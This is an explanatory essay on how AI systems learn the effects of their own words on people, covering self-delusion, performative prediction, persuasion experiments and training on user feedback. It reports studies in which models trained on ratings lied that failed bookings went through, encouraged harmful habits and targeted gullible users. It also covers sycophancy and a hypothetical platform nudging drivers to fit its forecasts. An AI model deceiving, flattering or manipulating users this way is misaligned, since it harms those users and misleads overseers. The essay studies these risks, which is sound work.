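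Training a tutor to succeed with many kinds of pupils creates an incentive for it to learn a causal model, but Richens and Everitt caution that the incentive is not enough if the training data do not determine that model.

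## How interaction supplies knowledge of one's own effects

A tutoring program trained on transcripts of human teachers learns how pupils responded to those teachers. "I found this hard too" may comfort a pupil when a teacher she admires says it, but sound absurd when a computer does. The program needs to know its own-output effects, which are the changes in a pupil's beliefs or behaviour caused by what the program itself says. Transcripts made before the program existed cannot include these effects.

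The program may still guess its effects well by analogy with human teachers, but to learn more it has to interact with pupils. During a lesson, it can ask a pupil questions and adjust to her reactions. Its developers can also retrain it on logs of past lessons or run experiments that deliberately vary what it says. But a model that has learned to predict other people's conversations can easily draw wrong conclusions from the ones it takes part in.

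### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model that watches many rounds, without seeing beforehand where the prize is, learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, and its forecasts are perfect.

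Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. The correct probability, P(prize | do(open box 1)), is one half, because the prize's location, a confounder, guided the expert's choice but not the model's. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake self-delusion.

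The delusion can survive repeated failure. In another of their examples, a player chooses among five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent each. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best by six (0.6/0.1), and the loss divides them by three (0.25/0.75). The odds have doubled overall, so the model is more confident in lever 3 after losing on it.

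In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, a model that reasoned this way settled on a wrong lever twice. In one of those runs, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times and won five times. A model that treated its pulls as interventions chose the best lever in 14 of the 15 final rounds across its three runs.

A language model can make the same mistake with the dinner invitations. It has learned that hosts write "Looking forward to seeing you on Friday" to guests who have accepted. If it writes that note without knowing whether a guest has accepted, it may then treat its own note as evidence that she has, and ask what she would like to drink.

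The error disappears if the model has access to everything that influenced both the expert's choices and the results. For example, a player who knows where the prize is makes the same forecast no matter who opens the box. The error is also small if the conversation reveals nearly everything relevant about the other person, which is why transcripts between strangers were a good case for adjustment.

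Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training in which the model acts and an expert then reveals what the expert would have done, which requires access to an expert. Records of people's reactions to the model's own words are an alternative, because the model chose those words knowing only what was in the conversation. The words must be labelled as the model's, though. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that retrains on its own text as if experts had written it will only confirm its delusions.

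### Why random variation helps

Even a system that can identify its own words may be unable to determine their effects. Researchers call a forecast performative if making it changes the outcome, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how making such a forecast can cause it to come true or turn out wrong. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

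Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past records reveal such effects. They write the quantity they want as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for people with characteristics x if the system's output is ŷ. When the output is a fixed function of x, the records provably do not, in general, determine this average.

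Suppose that a chatbot rates each user's distress x on a scale from 0 to 10 and always gives exactly that amount of reassurance, so r = x. Its logs show that distress on the following day is 0.7x. Two explanations fit equally well:

next day's distress = 0.5x + 0.2r
next day's distress = 0.9x − 0.2r

Reassurance increases distress in the first formula and reduces it in the second. We can't tell from the logs which formula is correct, because reassurance (r) always equals distress (x) in them. But if the chatbot sometimes gives a user with a distress of 5 a reassurance of 6, the first formula predicts a distress of 3.7 the next day and the second predicts 3.3.

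Random variation in the output therefore solves the problem, at least for outputs that had some chance of being given to the kind of people in question. In simulations based on census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even a little variation was enough. Two other remedies work without randomness if the effects of the person's characteristics and of the output add up. The first works when the output depends on those characteristics in a more complicated way than the rest of the outcome does. Suppose reassurance rose with the square of a person's distress, while later distress would otherwise be proportional to earlier distress. Any curve in the logged relationship between earlier and later distress would then be due to the reassurance. The second works when the output comes in categories, as when everyone above a cut-off gets a message. People just above and just below the cut-off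 are nearly alike, so the message probably caused any jump in outcomes between them. All of these remedies require a record of the system's outputs.

Language models usually vary their replies at random in ordinary use, which a lender can hardly do with interest rates. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word and draws one, so two users who type the same thing may get different answers. Like the coin toss in World B, the draw does not depend on the user's hidden circumstances. The developer can also store everything that went into a reply, whereas Facebook did not keep everything that determined who saw an advertisement. Chat logs can therefore be much better evidence about effects than most records of human conversation.

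The logs still have gaps. If a model is brisk with grieving users once in 10,000 conversations, its logs contain almost no evidence of how briskness affects them. Features of replies also vary together. Warm replies may usually be long, for example, which makes it hard to separate the effects of warmth and length. Developers can also remove most of the variation in replies by always choosing the most likely word. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that what a system tells one person doesn't affect others, and that its outputs don't change the mix of people who use it. A chatbot that attracts people who like flattery by flattering its users breaks the second assumption.

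### Learning within one conversation

A tutor who sees a pupil frown and tries another explanation is running a small experiment. A system that has only read about experiments can learn to run them. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained programs to imitate recordings of an expert experimenter. Each recording involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to raise whichever variable the task required.

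In the training recordings, D never affected E. The researchers then let the programs act on new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. The programs ran the experiments, found the link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Their choices were closer to the best possible choices than to those of simple rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. In a text game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined which object earned a reward. The model wasn't told which. It first read four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then find out by experiment that the third feature was the relevant one, but only if the examples included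 explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

So even if a model doesn't know how a particular person would respond, it may have learned from passive data how to find out. It could learn this from transcripts of skilled canvassers or accounts of people debugging software. This weakens the part of the objection that relies on the data being passive, but only for systems that later interact with people.

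The five variables are much easier to study than people, because their links stayed the same throughout each round of experiments, whereas someone who has heard a bad argument may be warier of the next one. Lampinen and colleagues expect training with real interaction to produce more robust strategies. But a model that can experiment may still not do so, as when o3 asked its human targets almost nothing.

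*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o shifted political opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52 per cent more. This may be because the models learned about each person as they went along, but the conversations averaged seven turns, so people also read far more than 200 words.

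A later experiment suggests that the amount of material matters a great deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited AI systems to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, about 50 words every minute and a half. The systems became 4.2 percentage points less persuasive, although they had about as many turns as before in which to react to what people wrote (6.4 against 6.5). Short messages may also leave less room to respond to someone's concerns, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the amount of material from the effect of responding to the person.

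### How many people a test needs

One conversation provides only a few noisy reactions, so reliable knowledge of effects has to come from many. Suppose that half of all users agree to a request in its usual wording, and a developer wants to know whether a new wording raises this to 52 per cent. She assigns the wordings at random. By the usual standards, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance (called the power) of detecting a real one. For each wording she needs

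n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 people

That is about 20,000 people per test, so a million conversations with different people are enough for about 50 tests. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

| True effect, from a base of 50% | People per wording | Tests per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 12 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 50 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 320 |
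| 10 points | 390 | 1,300 |

A developer can learn more from the same data by varying several things at once. If she independently randomises ten features of every conversation, each conversation counts towards all ten comparisons. Large companies have plenty of data even without this method, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A hundred million conversations would be enough for about 5,000 separate tests, each able to detect a two-point difference.

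Adding users doesn't provide more trials on any one person. Someone who had one conversation a day would need about 54 years to provide the 20,000 trials for a single test that could detect a two-point difference, even if nothing about her changed. With 100 conversations, split evenly between two wordings, a developer could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points. A system therefore has to learn about a person mainly from others who resemble her.

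Finding out who responds to what also takes more people than finding out what works on average. A developer needs about 20,000 people to detect that a wording works two points better on average, but about 80,000 to detect that it works two points better on one half of the users than on the other.

### Training on changes of belief

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show what a system can gain from this kind of pooled knowledge. 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used the first conversations to make the models more persuasive in two ways.

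Researchers trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 percentage points to the average shift in opinion, which could easily be chance. For other models, they trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would move, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 percentage points for the open models. One open model with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

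The scoring model is similar to the search program from premise 3, but its scores come from conversations in which a language model was the speaker, so it had evidence of how such a speaker's words affect listeners. Imitation may have failed because some conversations succeeded only when the listener was easy to persuade, and the same words might not work on other listeners.

The gain averaged only 0.63 points for the leading commercial models of the time, which was much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too alike for the choice between them to matter much. Other training by developers made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in initial training would add 1.6 points.

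Information about the individual helped little. Giving models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the wider evidence conflicting, because a 2024 study found that messages matched to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones.

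The effects were on persuasion, much of which seems to have worked by supplying facts and evidence. But the scoring model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This drop was probably a by-product, since telling one model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Persuasion also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message, and 95.7 per cent of them passed the accuracy test.

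The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with highly experienced persuaders. The systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The researchers then showed 43 of the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written instead. The debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Each debater had feedback on only about 20 conversations, far too few to reveal which of their habits worked. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so the advantage extends to behaviour.

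Developers can get around the shortage of human listeners by simulating them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a model on changes in simulated listeners' beliefs, and the model's skill carried over to simulated listeners not used in training. How useful this is against people depends on how closely the simulations match people's responses, and the errors in simulated survey experiments are a reason for caution.

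### Training on approval and engagement

Measuring beliefs before and after every conversation is expensive. Companies have cheaper signals, such as thumbs-up ratings. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists others that researchers have used, including the length of users' replies.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from such ratings. They started with a small Llama model already trained to be safe and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it on the users' ratings of its latest replies. Within a few rounds, it was claiming that failed bookings had gone through, encouraging users' harmful habits, and agreeing with even the most extreme political views.

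In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not mention that these users were gullible.

Personal information mattered far more here than in the political experiments, probably because people differed more in how they responded. The researchers had designed the two groups of users to react in opposite ways, so the best reply for one was the worst for the other. In the political experiments, much the same approach seems to have worked on most people, so a system had less to gain from telling them apart.

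Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them. The harmful models' scores often did not change on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was unstable. The experiment shows that a system can learn targeted manipulation from ratings if some users reward it, but it does not measure how many real users do.

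Meta has trained chatbots using real users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, the company compared each new version with a baseline for seven days on randomly chosen groups of users. Seven of the eight versions tested increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

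Most of the training signal came from paid annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help select training examples. A user may stop writing because the reply was dull or for an unrelated reason. The team found users' behaviour a noisy signal, and regard using it effectively in reinforcement learning (training by reward) as an open problem.

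More engagement is not in itself a sign of manipulation, since people also talk longer when they enjoy the conversation more. But the company learned how its own systems affected real people, which it could not have learned from earlier text. The weekly tests measured each version as a whole, so they showed that a version worked but not which of its features was responsible.

### Making people fit the forecast

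The argument about human models is that accurate forecasts enable influence, but influence can also make forecasts more accurate. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how risky its drivers are. The platform predicts how often each driver in a sample will use the app while driving in a week's time. During the week, it sends some drivers more notifications and others fewer, to move their behaviour towards the predictions. The insurer then compares the forecasts with the drivers' behaviour and is impressed by how closely they match.

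For drivers of a given kind, the expected squared error of an ordinary forecast is

σ² + b² + v

Here σ² is the random variation among the drivers, b is their true average minus the average forecast, and v is the variation in the forecast that comes from limited training data. If the platform changes the drivers' average behaviour by τ, the error becomes

σ̃² + (b + τ)² + v

where σ̃² is the random variation after the interference. Suppose that the drivers use the app 20 times a week on average, the forecast is 30, σ² is 25 and v is 4. Then b is −10 and the error is 25 + 100 + 4 = 129. If notifications raise average use by 10 and leave the random variation unchanged, the error falls to 29. Any push of between 0 and 20 makes the forecast look better. It also makes the drivers more dangerous, which is the last thing the insurer wants.

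Shmueli and Tafti's scenario is hypothetical, and they give no evidence that a platform has done this. They think a customer's routine randomised tests would probably not expose it, because random assignment spreads the affected drivers evenly across both groups. A platform could also do it by accident, if it rewarded a trial-and-error learner for keeping its prediction errors small and let the learner choose the notifications. *Performative Prediction* (2023) argues more generally that firms can use forecasts that influence outcomes to pursue their own aims.

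A system that interacts with people may forecast their behaviour accurately because it understands them well or because it has made them more predictable. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking its forecasts on people it has not interacted with.

### Delay, approval and adaptation

Immediate reactions are a poor guide to lasting effects. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. If 40 per cent of a two-point effect survives, detecting the remaining 0.8 points takes about 61,000 people per version, compared with 9,800 for the full two points, and some of them will not return to answer. A con artist who spends months on each victim has even fewer results to learn from.

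Approval is also a poor measure of belief. A user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with her politics even if it hasn't changed her mind about anything, so training on ratings could make a system pleasing without making it persuasive. But pleasing people can be enough to harm them, as with the booking assistant. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people see a system's behaviour before they rate it, so the system can earn better ratings by influencing them.

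People adapt as well, as the Lucas critique would suggest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot became less persuasive when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected online comments from users who had noticed flattery. Some now used the chatbot only for practical tasks, though the comments don't show how common this is. A system that keeps retraining on recent conversations can follow these changes, but it gets few reactions from people who have left, and they are often the ones its methods no longer work on.
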